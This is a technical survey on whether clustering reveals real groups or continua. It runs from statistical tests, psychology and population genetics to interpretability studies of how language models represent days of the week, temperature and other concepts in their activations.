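SigClust can also fail to reject when there are real groups. K-means with two clusters tends to split the data along the widest direction, so it can miss groups that differ only along a narrow one. Estimating the variances can also introduce error. Huang and colleagues found that the original version rejected far too often when one direction had much more variance than the rest, and they proposed a correction.

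### Real groups that go undetected

Dalmaijer and colleagues measured the opposite risk, that an analysis overlooks groups that exist. They simulated Gaussian groups and counted a result as a detection if the silhouette score reached 0.5. Their measure of separation, Δ, is the distance between group centres in standard deviations. If the groups differ by δᵢ on feature i, then

Δ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

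so many small differences can add up to a clear separation. In their worked example, the groups differ slightly on 20 features, moderately on 12 and strongly on 4, which gives a Δ of 2.7.

K-means needed a Δ of about 4 to detect equally large groups reliably, while fuzzy clustering and mixture models needed about 3. If one group contained only 10 percent of the points, k-means needed a Δ of 5 or more. The authors recommend 20 to 30 observations per expected group, and found that adding more observations to an already sufficient sample did little to increase power.

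Larger samples could make detection less likely. With two equal groups at a Δ of 3, k-means passed the threshold in 58 percent of simulations with 10 points but in only 22 percent with 160. This is probably because the silhouette for such groups is usually just below 0.5, and small samples exceed that value by chance more often. The threshold therefore often rejects a real division, even though a cut halfway between the two centres would put about 93 percent of the points in the right group.

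Dalmaijer and colleagues also report no false positives in 100 simulations without groups, but these used only a single Gaussian cloud with two uncorrelated features. The segment would have produced false positives.

Reducing dimensions before clustering also changes the separation between groups. In these simulations, UMAP brought groups closer together when their Δ was below about 3 and pushed them further apart when it was above 4. Wide gaps in a UMAP plot may therefore exaggerate the gaps in the original data.

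### Single-cell data and the double use of data

Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells and cluster the cells to look for cell types. Testing whether the clusters differ in the activity of some gene doesn't confirm that they are real groups. An ordinary test will find a difference even in data without groups, because the clustering algorithm has already separated the cells by their gene activity.

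If k-means splits 100 points spread evenly over the segment into two halves, the means of the halves are 0.5 apart, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.03. A t-test then gives a t-value of about 17 and a tiny p-value. But the test assumes that the groups were defined before anyone looked at the data, and here k-means created the groups from the same numbers that the test compares.

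Clustering one half of the cells and testing the other half doesn't fully solve the problem. The analyst still has to assign the second half to clusters, and if that assignment uses the genes under test, the test is circular again. *Rank-transformed subsampling* avoids this by using the first half only to choose a direction, then testing the second half for multiple peaks along that direction, without sorting the points into groups.

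Newer methods correct the p-value for the clustering step by measuring how surprising the difference between two clusters is, given that the algorithm picked those clusters. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) does this for merges in a hierarchical tree, and *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) does it when the analyst doesn't know how the variables vary together. The second paper's tests assume Gaussian noise, but after k-means they still had fairly low false positive rates in simulations that violated that assumption. In one simulation, where 5 percent of the entries were censored at zero, they rejected at most 7.1 percent of true null hypotheses.

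These corrections don't test for a gap between clusters, because their null hypothesis is that the two clusters have the same underlying mean. If cells lie along a smooth gradient from immature to mature, the two halves have different means, and a correct test should reject the null. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) includes a more direct check, the dip test, applied to a gene's activity across the cells in both clusters. If the dip test rejects its null, that is evidence that the gene's activity has separate peaks.

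In *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data* (2023), Grabski, Street and Irizarry argued that popular clustering methods ignore statistical uncertainty and so encourage overconfident claims of new cell types. Their method extends the one in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014), which applies SigClust's reasoning to each split in a tree. At every split, it tests whether a single population could have produced a division that strong, and merges the branches if so. They applied it to the Human Lung Cell Atlas and an atlas of the mouse cerebellum, and found several cases in which the published clusters divided cells too finely.

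That is good evidence against the clusters that failed. The clusters that passed are harder to interpret, because a continuous path of development can also differ from the single-population model, just as the segment differs from a Gaussian.

### Taxometrics and personality types

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conditions such as depression are categories or the extreme ends of continuous traits. Paul Meehl developed taxometric methods to decide between the two. These methods compare a categorical model, in which people belong to one of two groups, with a dimensional model, in which people vary along one or more continuous traits.

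One of these methods, MAXCOV, needs at least three indicators of the condition, such as scores for low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest. The analyst sorts people by one indicator, divides them into successive slices, and computes the covariance of the other two within each slice. Suppose there are two groups and the indicators are unrelated within each. If a slice contains a share p of one group, the covariance is

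p(1 − p) · D₁ · D₂

where D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the group means on the two indicators. This is close to zero in slices that contain mostly one group and reaches a peak where the groups are equally mixed. If the trait is continuous, the curve tends to have no such peak.

The curves are often ambiguous, so researchers now simulate one data set from a categorical model and one from a dimensional model, both matched to the real data, and compare the resulting curves with the observed one. The comparison curve fit index is the observed curve's distance from the dimensional curve divided by the sum of its distances from both simulated curves. Values near 1 favour categories, those near 0 favour dimensions, and those near 0.5 favour neither. A dimensional result does not rule out groups, since a rare group or weak indicators can leave the curve without a clear peak. Because the method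 compares only two models, it may also give misleading results for data that fit neither.

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) gathered 317 findings that used this index, from 183 articles. Dimensional findings outnumbered categorical ones five to one, and psychological disorders were no more likely to look categorical than normal personality differences. Six variables remained plausible categories, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder. Findings that used the index were 4.88 times more likely to be dimensional than 185 findings from studies that had not used it, which suggests that many of the older categories came from misread curves.

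Gerlach, Farb and colleagues (2018) nevertheless argued for personality types in *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types across four large data sets*. They fitted Gaussian mixture models to questionnaire scores on five broad traits from more than 1.5 million people. The standard procedure produced many more than four clusters, so they checked whether the region around each cluster was denser than in data where they had shuffled every trait separately. Four clusters passed this test and reappeared across the data sets: average, reserved, self-centred and role model.

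The shuffling removes many spurious clusters, but it also destroys every relationship between the traits. So a single lopsided cloud, in which the traits depend on one another, could have regions denser than the shuffled data without containing separate types. Freudenstein, Strauch and colleagues (2019) disputed the result on other grounds in *Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive*. Even if the dense regions are real, they may be concentrations within a continuum rather than four groups with empty space between them. Such concentrations may still be useful for describing a population.

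### Human genetic variation and the effect of sampling

The dispute over human genetic clusters began with a 2002 study by Noah Rosenberg and colleagues. They examined 377 genetic markers in 1,056 people from 52 populations, using a program that gives each person partial membership in k clusters. They found six main clusters, five of which matched major geographic regions. Differences among these regions accounted for only 3 to 5 percent of the genetic variation, and differences between individuals within the same population for 93 to 95 percent.

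In *Evidence for gradients of human genetic diversity within and among continents*, Serre and Pääbo (2004) objected that the study's sampling could have produced the clusters. Even if genetic variation changes gradually with distance, the data will contain gaps when researchers sample only a few widely separated places. When Serre and Pääbo chose individuals more evenly from around the world, they found gradients instead of distinct clusters.

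Suppose a researcher samples the segment evenly but skips its middle fifth. Two clusters now explain 87 percent of the variance instead of 75 percent, and as the sample grows, the dip approaches about 0.08 instead of zero. With a few hundred points, the dip test will reject a single peak. The sample does have a gap, but the segment doesn't. A test that uses only the sampled points cannot show whether a gap exists in the world or comes from the sampling.

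Rosenberg and colleagues (2005) replied in *Clines, clusters, and the effect of study design on the inference of human population structure*. They increased the number of markers to 993 and varied the number of people, markers and clusters, and how evenly the sample was spread geographically. Geographic evenness had comparatively little effect on how clearly people fell into clusters. Genetic distance between pairs of populations rose gradually with geographic distance, but most pairs separated by a barrier such as an ocean, the Himalayas or the Sahara were slightly further apart genetically than equally distant pairs on the same side.

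This comparison is more informative than the clusters because it uses a second measurement, geographic distance, to distinguish gradual change from steps. It partly supports both sides. Most of the change is gradual, as Serre and Pääbo argued, but there are also small steps that their even sampling had not revealed. With enough markers, an algorithm can use those steps to sort people by region, even though the steps are small compared with the variation within each population. People from intermediate places often had mixed membership, which a list of separate groups would not show.

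Ecologists face a similar problem when they divide vegetation into types, since it often changes gradually across a landscape. *Beyond central-tendency* simulated five successive increases in the number of survey sites and tracked which sites changed groups. Sites with few close connections to others were the most likely to move, and removing them made the classification more stable. This may help with drawing a map, but it also removes some of the intermediate sites that would reveal a continuum.

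For a neural network, the sample is the set of inputs a researcher chooses to run. If those inputs are only the words "cold", "warm" and "hot", most temperatures are missing, so gaps between the three sets of activations could come from either the choice of words or the model. Adding intermediate phrases such as "slightly warm" or "15 degrees" can help separate these explanations. As in the genetic study, the researcher can then test whether activations change more across a supposed boundary than over an equal temperature difference on either side of it.

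## Whether the structure inside models is continuous

A claim that a model represents temperature continuously may be about the concept, the activations or the model's response. The concept is continuous because any two temperatures have others between them. The observed activations are continuous if inputs with intermediate temperatures produce intermediate activations, so that the activations trace a curve without gaps. The response is continuous if the output changes at a fairly steady pace as a researcher moves an activation along that curve. A neural network computes a continuous function, so its output can't jump, but it can stay almost constant over a long stretch of the curve and then change almost completely over a short one.

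A concept can be continuous even if a model's representation of it is not. Time is continuous, for example, but a model might represent only the seven named days. Fitting a smooth curve through those seven can't show whether the model represents anything between them, because the fitting supplies the points in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that all those points stand for meaningful values of the concept. They argue that supporting this assumption requires showing both that natural inputs produce the intermediate activations and that those activations affect behaviour as intermediate values of the concept should.

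### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues found circles in two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, by grouping similar SAE latents. In both models, the days of the week and the months each lie in order around a circle. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century do too. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, which are the directions of second- and third-greatest variation. The first component measures intensity and sets the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

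Two scores were used to check that a circle was one two-dimensional feature and not a pair of simpler ones. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates across many rotations of the plane. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow band across the plane. A high separability index and a low mixture index suggest a feature that cannot be split. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the two scores combined.

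These scores are weak evidence of continuity because seven isolated states would score almost as well as an unbroken ring. By direct calculation from the definition, the best band contains about 22 percent of points spread evenly around a circle and about 29 percent of points at the corners of a regular heptagon.

A model can also have a circle without doing anything useful with it. Engels and colleagues gave models 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral solved 31 of the day problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, though it has circles for both days and months.

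In the two better models, moving the position on the circle changed the answer. The researchers trained a linear map from the top five principal components to a unit circle, with one angle for each day. They then replaced the model's position with the angle of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Intervening on the plane they found through SAE latents also changed the answer in Mistral, though slightly less effectively at the layer where they found it.

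They then set Mistral's activation to positions across the disc, from the centre out to twice the normal radius, and the top-scoring answer depended on the angle. This is good evidence that the angle encodes the day. But they recorded only the top-scoring answer, which has to be one of seven days, so a model that distinguished every angle could produce the same map as one that distinguished only seven sectors.

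It is also unclear whether these models do arithmetic on the circle. Gupta and colleagues note that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute. They cite 2026 work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who argue that Llama handles such concepts through base-10 addition.

Engels and colleagues acknowledged that the days in the circles they had found sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. They therefore gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early versions moved towards Sunday and the late ones towards Tuesday, and "morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. The researchers took this as evidence that the model can put intermediate times in their expected places. The direction of the shifts supports that reading, but the strength of the evidence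 also depends on how large the shifts are and whether phrases unrelated to time cause similar ones.

### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Days of the week are an awkward test case because language already treats them as separate items. Bhalla and colleagues included several concepts with many more values. They ran prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19, and plotted the main directions of variation.

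| Concept | Shape | Inputs | Words tracked while steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Paraboloid, with hue around it | About 900 hex codes | "red" to "purple" |
| Temperature | Line | 150 temperatures in Fahrenheit | "freezing" to "burning" |
| Age | Line | 99 ages | "young", "middle", "old", "elderly" |
| Year | Helix | 199 years | "17" to "21" |
| Day of the week | Circle | 420 prompts giving a time and a day | The seven days |
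| Geography | Branching tree | About 4,000 coordinates | Not steered |
| Formality | Line | 1,000 texts | Not steered |
| Sentence length | Line | 5,000 texts | Not steered |
| Political bias | One-dimensional continuum | Varies | Not steered |

The plots for temperature and age are better evidence of continuous activations than any plot that arranges days in a circle. If the model sorted 99 ages into four or five states, the points would gather in four or five places, but they form a smooth progression. This evidence is mostly visual, though, and each plot uses a single sentence template, such as "They are 40 years old." It supports continuity within a given template, at steps of about one year or one degree.

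For five of the concepts, the researchers also tested how steering, or changing an activation during the model's computation, affected the output. They divided the range of each concept into 5 to 10 bins of equal width, averaged the activations in each bin, and placed 5 to 10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair of neighbouring averages. They then shifted the activation of one base prompt to each of these points in turn. As they moved it along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "chilly" and "warm" rose and fell smoothly.

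So the steering followed a chain of straight segments between averages. If the 150 temperatures are evenly spaced, each average covers 15 to 30 of them. Using straight segments introduces little error when the bins are narrow. On a circle with seven averages, the middle of each segment lies inside the circle by about 10 percent of the radius. But the test can't show that the model ever uses the points on those segments, because the researchers created them by interpolation.

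The smooth probabilities also don't establish that the response changes evenly, because a probability that stays near zero, climbs steeply and levels off near one is smooth too. One has to measure how much the output changes for each equal step along the curve to distinguish a steady gradient from plateaus joined by steep, smooth rises.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared a curve in activation space with one in output space. They used Llama 3.1 8B again, but at layer 28, with questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each correct answer and connected the averages with a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces.

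The second curve ran through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. To measure distance between two sets of probabilities p and q, they used the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

Distances along the two curves agreed closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. The shape of the activation curve therefore carries information about how the model's answers relate to each other. But these figures don't test what happens between one answer and the next, because the compared points are the averages for each answer.

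The steering experiments did test points between the answers. For each pair of answers, the researchers moved the activation through 50 points, once along the curve and once in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, then to Thursday. Along the straight line, it often skipped the days in between, which the researchers call "teleportation", and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Across the four tasks, steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than steering in a straight line did.

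They also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activation curve accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the resulting path, compared with 42 percent for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 47 and 24 percent.

This is strong evidence that the order of the values matters in the model, and that following a curved path controls it better than following a straight one. There is much weaker evidence that the points in between mean anything. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the model gives some probability to each. That could be how it represents uncertainty between the two days, or it could simply result from mixing two activations close to the output, where few layers remain to process them.

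One of the paper's experiments used a concept that really is continuous: the position of a simulated car in a valley, which can be any number from −1.2 to 0.6. The researchers trained a small video model on the car and fitted a curve to the activations of the model's image encoder. Steering along this curve made the car move smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, while steering in a straight line made it blur and then appear at the far end. The frames are good evidence because a car drawn halfway up the hill clearly shows an intermediate position. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between distances on the activation and output curves. This is less persuasive because the "output" was a set of probabilities calculated from each activation's distance to the average activation for each position, so some agreement was built in.

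### Why text produces circles and curves

These models arrange the months in a circle, with December next to January, without being told to. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such shapes to a regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. After adjusting for how common each word is, March and April should appear together about as often as September and October.

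They call this translation symmetry. If Pᵢ is the probability of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability of words i and j occurring together, it means that

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ · Pⱼ · C(distance between i and j)

for some function C. Word-embedding models, the simplest kind of language model, learn only from such co-occurrences. Earlier work had shown that their vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of a table whose entries are roughly log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ). For months, each row of the table is the previous row moved along by one place, and the eigenvectors of any table like this are sine and cosine waves. A word at position x in the cycle therefore gets the coordinates

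a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

where x runs from −1 to 1 over the year. The first two coordinates trace a circle. The later ones add faster ripples, which get smaller because the amplitudes aₙ shrink. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance at a rate set by σ, then with many evenly spaced words aₙ is proportional to √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can recover a year or a location from a few of these waves, which would explain why earlier researchers could decode dates and coordinates so easily. The predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and, to a good approximation, the activations of large language models, although the proofs cover only the embeddings.

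Karkada and colleagues also deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months (excluding "May") still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to reconstruct the calendar. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

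This supports a continuous reading of the time of year. The season acts as a hidden variable that influences thousands of words, and some of those words fall between one month and the next in the cycle. But the theory is about where words go, and a formula that gives a point for every x doesn't guarantee that a word or activation lies at each point.

The problem is worse with only seven days. Waves that complete one and eight cycles per week have the same values at seven evenly spaced days. The day names therefore can't determine the path between them, and a smooth ring is only the simplest curve that passes through all seven.

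*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), by Alexander Modell and colleagues, takes a more abstract approach. Gupta and colleagues describe it as relating geometry in activation space to structure in an underlying space of feature values. Such a theory can predict what a continuous concept should look like inside a model, but researchers still have to check whether the model represents a given concept as continuous.

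### Seven states on the weekday ring

Gupta and colleagues made that check for the days of the week. They built the ring as Wurgaft and colleagues had, by fitting a closed spline through the average activations for the seven days. They tested it in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and their main results are for Llama.

They avoided questions whose answer is a day, because such prompts might themselves force the model to choose one of seven options. At the answer position of the earlier arithmetic prompts, the seven days received 74 percent of the probability. The new prompts were sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", where the days received only 2 percent at the final full stop. The researchers changed the activation at the word "Monday" in layer 2 and measured the effect at the full stop. If the prompt's own day has average activation c, they replaced its activation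 a with

a + s(u) − c

where s(u) is the point at position u on the ring.

As the researchers moved around the ring in equal increments, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, like a staircase with seven steps. When they steered at layer 28, the output changed much more smoothly. They argue that early layers represent the day itself while late layers represent the coming output, so smoothness in late layers is little evidence about the earlier representation. In line with this, the steps grew sharper as the signal passed through more layers.

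On the arithmetic prompts, too, steering at the day's name in layer 2 gave steps, while steering at the answer position in layer 28 gave a smooth curve. The interventions differ in position as well as depth. The first changes the day in the question and the second changes the day in the answer, so the two teams' results are compatible.

### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and others had previously found that the activations a model normally produces often lie on plateaus, regions where a small disturbance has little effect on later layers. Between the plateaus, small disturbances have large effects. Low sensitivity can therefore be a sign that an activation is normal for the model.

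Gupta and colleagues mapped this sensitivity over the whole disc around the ring. They used the Jacobian, a table of how much a tiny change in each number of the early activation changes each number of a late one. The size of the Jacobian had seven minima, one at each day, and the regions of low sensitivity stretched inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

The contrast depends heavily on direction. These are the ratios of sensitivity between days to sensitivity at days, measured on the ring:

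| Model | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | Random direction off the ring | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the effect is large along the ring, the direction that distinguishes one day from another. The spokes in the overall map are real but shallow, with a difference of only 12 percent in Llama. In GPT-2 XL, the effect is modest along the ring and almost absent elsewhere.

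The seven day names in the output vocabulary amplify the seven-step pattern but don't fully explain it. When the researchers removed those names from the output calculation, the effect became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. They also found a sevenfold rhythm in the scores of randomly chosen words, and the words with the strongest rhythm were no more similar to the day names than random words were.

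### Time of day and uncertainty

If the positions between days on the ring represent something, the most natural candidate is the time of day. Midnight should then lie roughly halfway between two days. Adjacent days in Llama are 44° to 60° apart, so activations for times near midnight should be about 22° to 30° from the centre of their day.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with 22 different hours in sentences such as "It was 11 pm on Tuesday." The shifts went in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

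The model does represent the hour, but 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lies outside the plane of the ring, and the main direction for clock time makes an angle of 88° with that plane. So the model seems to represent "Tuesday at 11 pm" as a combination of two features, a day and an hour, rather than as a single position in the week.

A steering experiment supports this. The prompts ended just before a time, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the researchers calculated the model's average predicted hour. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the direction that separates "late" from "early" moved it by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. The experiment is the most direct evidence against reading the ring as a clock, because it tests whether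 the model uses the position and not just whether the position varies.

The other possibility is that a point between Monday and Tuesday represents uncertainty about which day it is. This would fit the smooth exchange of probability that Wurgaft and colleagues observed. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves.", varying how strongly each favoured one day.

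As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed on the spoke of one day or the other. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke barely changed. When the wording favoured the other day, 76 to 95 percent of the activations lined up with that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

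Averaging the activations would have hidden this. Suppose half the activations lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, all at a distance of 0.43. Their mean lies in the direction of Tuesday, at a distance of about 0.27, where there may be no activations. A researcher who plotted only the average for each level of uncertainty could see the average move gradually from one day to the other and conclude that the model interpolates. The binned averages of Bhalla and colleagues could mislead in a similar way, although their plots of individual prompts reduce this risk somewhat for concepts such as temperature and age.

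The uncertainty result has two weak points. The two groups don't separate cleanly for neighbouring days, whose spokes are very close together, and the continuous interpretation is most plausible for those pairs. The researchers also took the activations from the final full stop, whereas in ordinary web text the ring is clearest at the day's name and shrinks to about a tenth of its size at later positions.

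### Natural text

Even if neither candidate fills the gaps, some other concept might. So Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and the rest to see where the activations fell.

The gaps between neighbouring days at first appeared to be full of activations. An activation was typically 0.65 ring radii from the centre of its own day, while the centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. This scatter could mean that context moves a day around the ring, or that context moves all seven days together, in which case the scatter has nothing to do with days.

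To separate these, the researchers made seven versions of each excerpt that differed only in the final day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This removes any movement that all days share but would not remove a rotation, because turning seven evenly spaced points about their centre does not move their average. After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven clear clusters.

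If the scatter is equal in all directions, the centres of neighbouring days are about 2 standard deviations apart before the subtraction and about 5.5 after it. At 2 standard deviations, neighbouring days may share a single peak, so a dip test on the raw activations could easily miss the division between them. The groups here were real, but the rest of the sentence blurred them. A continuous cloud in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the concept itself is continuous, unless the researcher has controlled for context.

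This control is only possible because the alternatives to "Tuesday" are known and easy to swap in. It would also miss intermediate values that appear later in the sentence. Llama processes text from left to right, so the "night" in "Tuesday night" can't affect the activation at "Tuesday".

### How far the weekday result extends

Together, these tests make a good case that Llama treats the days as seven states arranged in a circle. Gupta and colleagues dispute that the stretches between the days are meaningful. They don't claim that the circular arrangement is an accident, and the order of the days could still be useful to the model.

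The sensitivity map depends on the spline, which passes through seven averages and might leave the region of normal activations between them even if a better path existed. Gupta and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that it would be a problem for anyone who interprets or steers along such a fitted curve. They also accept that nobody has established what causes activation plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. The time-of-day steering and the web excerpts are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a link between low sensitivity and normal activations.

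The larger limit is that the study covers only one concept, days of the week, which has just seven values. Training text contains "Monday" and "Tuesday" millions of times but no word for a point between them, so training does little to make a model represent that point. Temperatures, ages and colours have many more values in text. Gupta and colleagues leave such concepts to future work, so their result justifies testing other curves but not assuming that they break up too.

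Some quantities vary continuously, such as how strongly a model that predicts text believes each possible explanation of what it has read. Engels and colleagues describe work by Adam Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained a transformer on sequences from a simple random process with hidden states. They predicted that its activations would arrange the possible beliefs in a fractal pattern, and found that pattern. The mean and spread of a distribution, the two parameters in *The Shape of Beliefs*, are also continuous. A value between two observed means is itself a possible mean, so intermediate points are easy to interpret, unlike the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues cite *The Shape of Beliefs* as evidence that steering in a straight line can shift the mean of the output correctly while disturbing its spread and shape.

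Temperature would be a good next test because it has many values but only a few common names. A researcher could fit a curve through the average activations for every tenth degree, then measure sensitivity at every degree. If sensitivity dipped only at every tenth degree, the dips would probably come from the fitting procedure. If it dipped around temperatures that people call "freezing" or "hot", the model might be grouping temperatures into a few states. If it stayed roughly level, and activations from real prompts fell all along the curve after the effect of context was subtracted, that would be much stronger evidence for a continuous representation than a smooth plot.

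## Clustering activations into concepts

Researchers often cluster a model's activations and treat each cluster as a concept. Clusters by themselves can't show that a model sorts its inputs into kinds, since clustering can divide even an unbroken segment or circle. Unlike a point on a segment or circle, an activation usually reflects several concepts at once, but a method like k-means gives it only one label.

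### From activations to named clusters

To cluster activations into concepts, a researcher picks a layer and the positions at which to record activations, runs a clustering algorithm on them, chooses the number of clusters, and looks at some members of each cluster to name it.

In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues clustered image activations into concepts with a method called ACE, which cut pictures into segments and grouped the segments by their activations. In 2022, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues used hierarchical clustering to group words by their in-context activations in BERT, an early language model. Four more recent studies use clusters in different ways.

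In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran k-means on activations from three models that process images, text or both, and used the centroids as "concept vectors". They scored each new activation by its dot product with a centroid. To find the centroid for a known concept such as "car", they tested every centroid as a detector on labelled validation data and kept the best one.

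In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) compared k-means with SAEs to see which would rediscover object categories without labels. They applied both methods to DINOv3, a vision model that divides each image into small patches.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds clustering into a small separate network. The network replaces each word's activation at a lower layer with an entry from a finite codebook, a step called vector quantisation, and then predicts the activations at a higher layer. The codebook can start as a set of k-means centroids, and training is close to running k-means continuously. For each activation, the network picks at random among the five nearest entries, with closer ones more likely, and each entry follows a running average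 of the activations assigned to it.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) set out to list the kinds of step that reasoning models take, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They averaged the activations within each sentence of the models' written reasoning and trained a TopK SAE on the averages. The SAE had only 5 to 50 latents, whereas a typical one has tens of thousands, and they describe it as effectively a clustering method.

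The choice of positions affects which concepts can appear. A cluster of image patches may correspond to a texture or part of an object, and a cluster of words to a topic or a part of speech. Averaging activations over a sentence preserves what stays the same throughout and blurs what changes from word to word, so it is suitable for finding reasoning steps but poorly suited to finding grammatical features.

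Naming a cluster can also make it look more distinct than it is. If a labeller sees only the members closest to the centroid, even an arbitrary slice of a continuum will look uniform, because the borderline cases are missing. Venhoff and colleagues reduced this risk by giving a language model 100 of the sentences that most strongly activated each latent, along with 100 random sentences from the same cluster.

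### Where the number of clusters came from

Goldberg and colleagues used 1,000 clusters for individual tokens and 50 for summaries of whole inputs, and chose both numbers from an elbow curve. Such a curve can bend even when the data contain no groups, as it did for the segment. Beattie and colleagues used 16,384 clusters to match the number of latents in their SAEs. This makes the comparison between the methods fair, but the number isn't based on how many groups the activations form. Garg and colleagues fixed the size of their network's codebook before training started.

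Venhoff and colleagues made the most systematic choice. For nine reasoning models, they trained SAEs at six layers and with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 latents. They then used a language model to score each resulting list of categories on three properties:

- Consistency: how accurately the language model can tell, from a category's description, which sentences belong to it.
- Completeness: how confidently it can place sentences in their assigned categories.
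- Independence: the share of category pairs whose descriptions it judges to be clearly different in meaning.

The average of the three scores rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20. The final lists had 5 to 15 categories.

None of these four ways of setting the number of clusters could have shown that there are no groups. An elbow curve doesn't test for a single group, a codebook has as many entries as its designer gives it, and the grid search began at five. The three scores don't test for gaps in the activations either. Temperatures divided into "cold", "mild" and "hot" could do well on all of them, because those words differ in meaning and people can apply them fairly consistently.

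Venhoff and colleagues also checked whether their categories were reproducible by training one 15-latent SAE five times from different random starting points and matching the latents between every pair of runs. On average, 93.3 percent of the latents had a close match, compared with about 30 percent in earlier research on large SAEs. They conclude that the categories come mainly from the geometry of the activations and not from the random start. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't establish that the activations form 15 groups, because the cut through the middle of an evenly covered segment is also highly reproducible. The high match rate does make it less likely that the categories are arbitrary in the way that arcs on an evenly covered circle are.

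### Several concepts in one activation

If an activation is a sum of points from several manifolds, as in the additive model, it has no single correct label.

Suppose each activation is the sum of a point on a circle for hue and a point on a circle for time of day. The circles have radius 1 and lie in perpendicular planes, and the two points vary independently. To identify the hue to within a twelfth of its circle and the time to within two hours, also a twelfth of its circle, k-means needs a centroid for every combination, or 12 × 12 = 144. A method that adds directions together needs only 12 for hue and 12 for time, or 24, with one of each active for any input. Both descriptions explain 97.7 percent of the variance. With only 24 centroids, k-means could divide one circle into four arcs and the other into six, which would explain about 86 percent.

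The difference grows quickly with the number of concepts. Five independent circles would need 12⁵, or 248,832, centroids but only 60 directions. The 16,384 clusters in the DINOv3 study are only enough to divide each of seven independent circles into four arcs.

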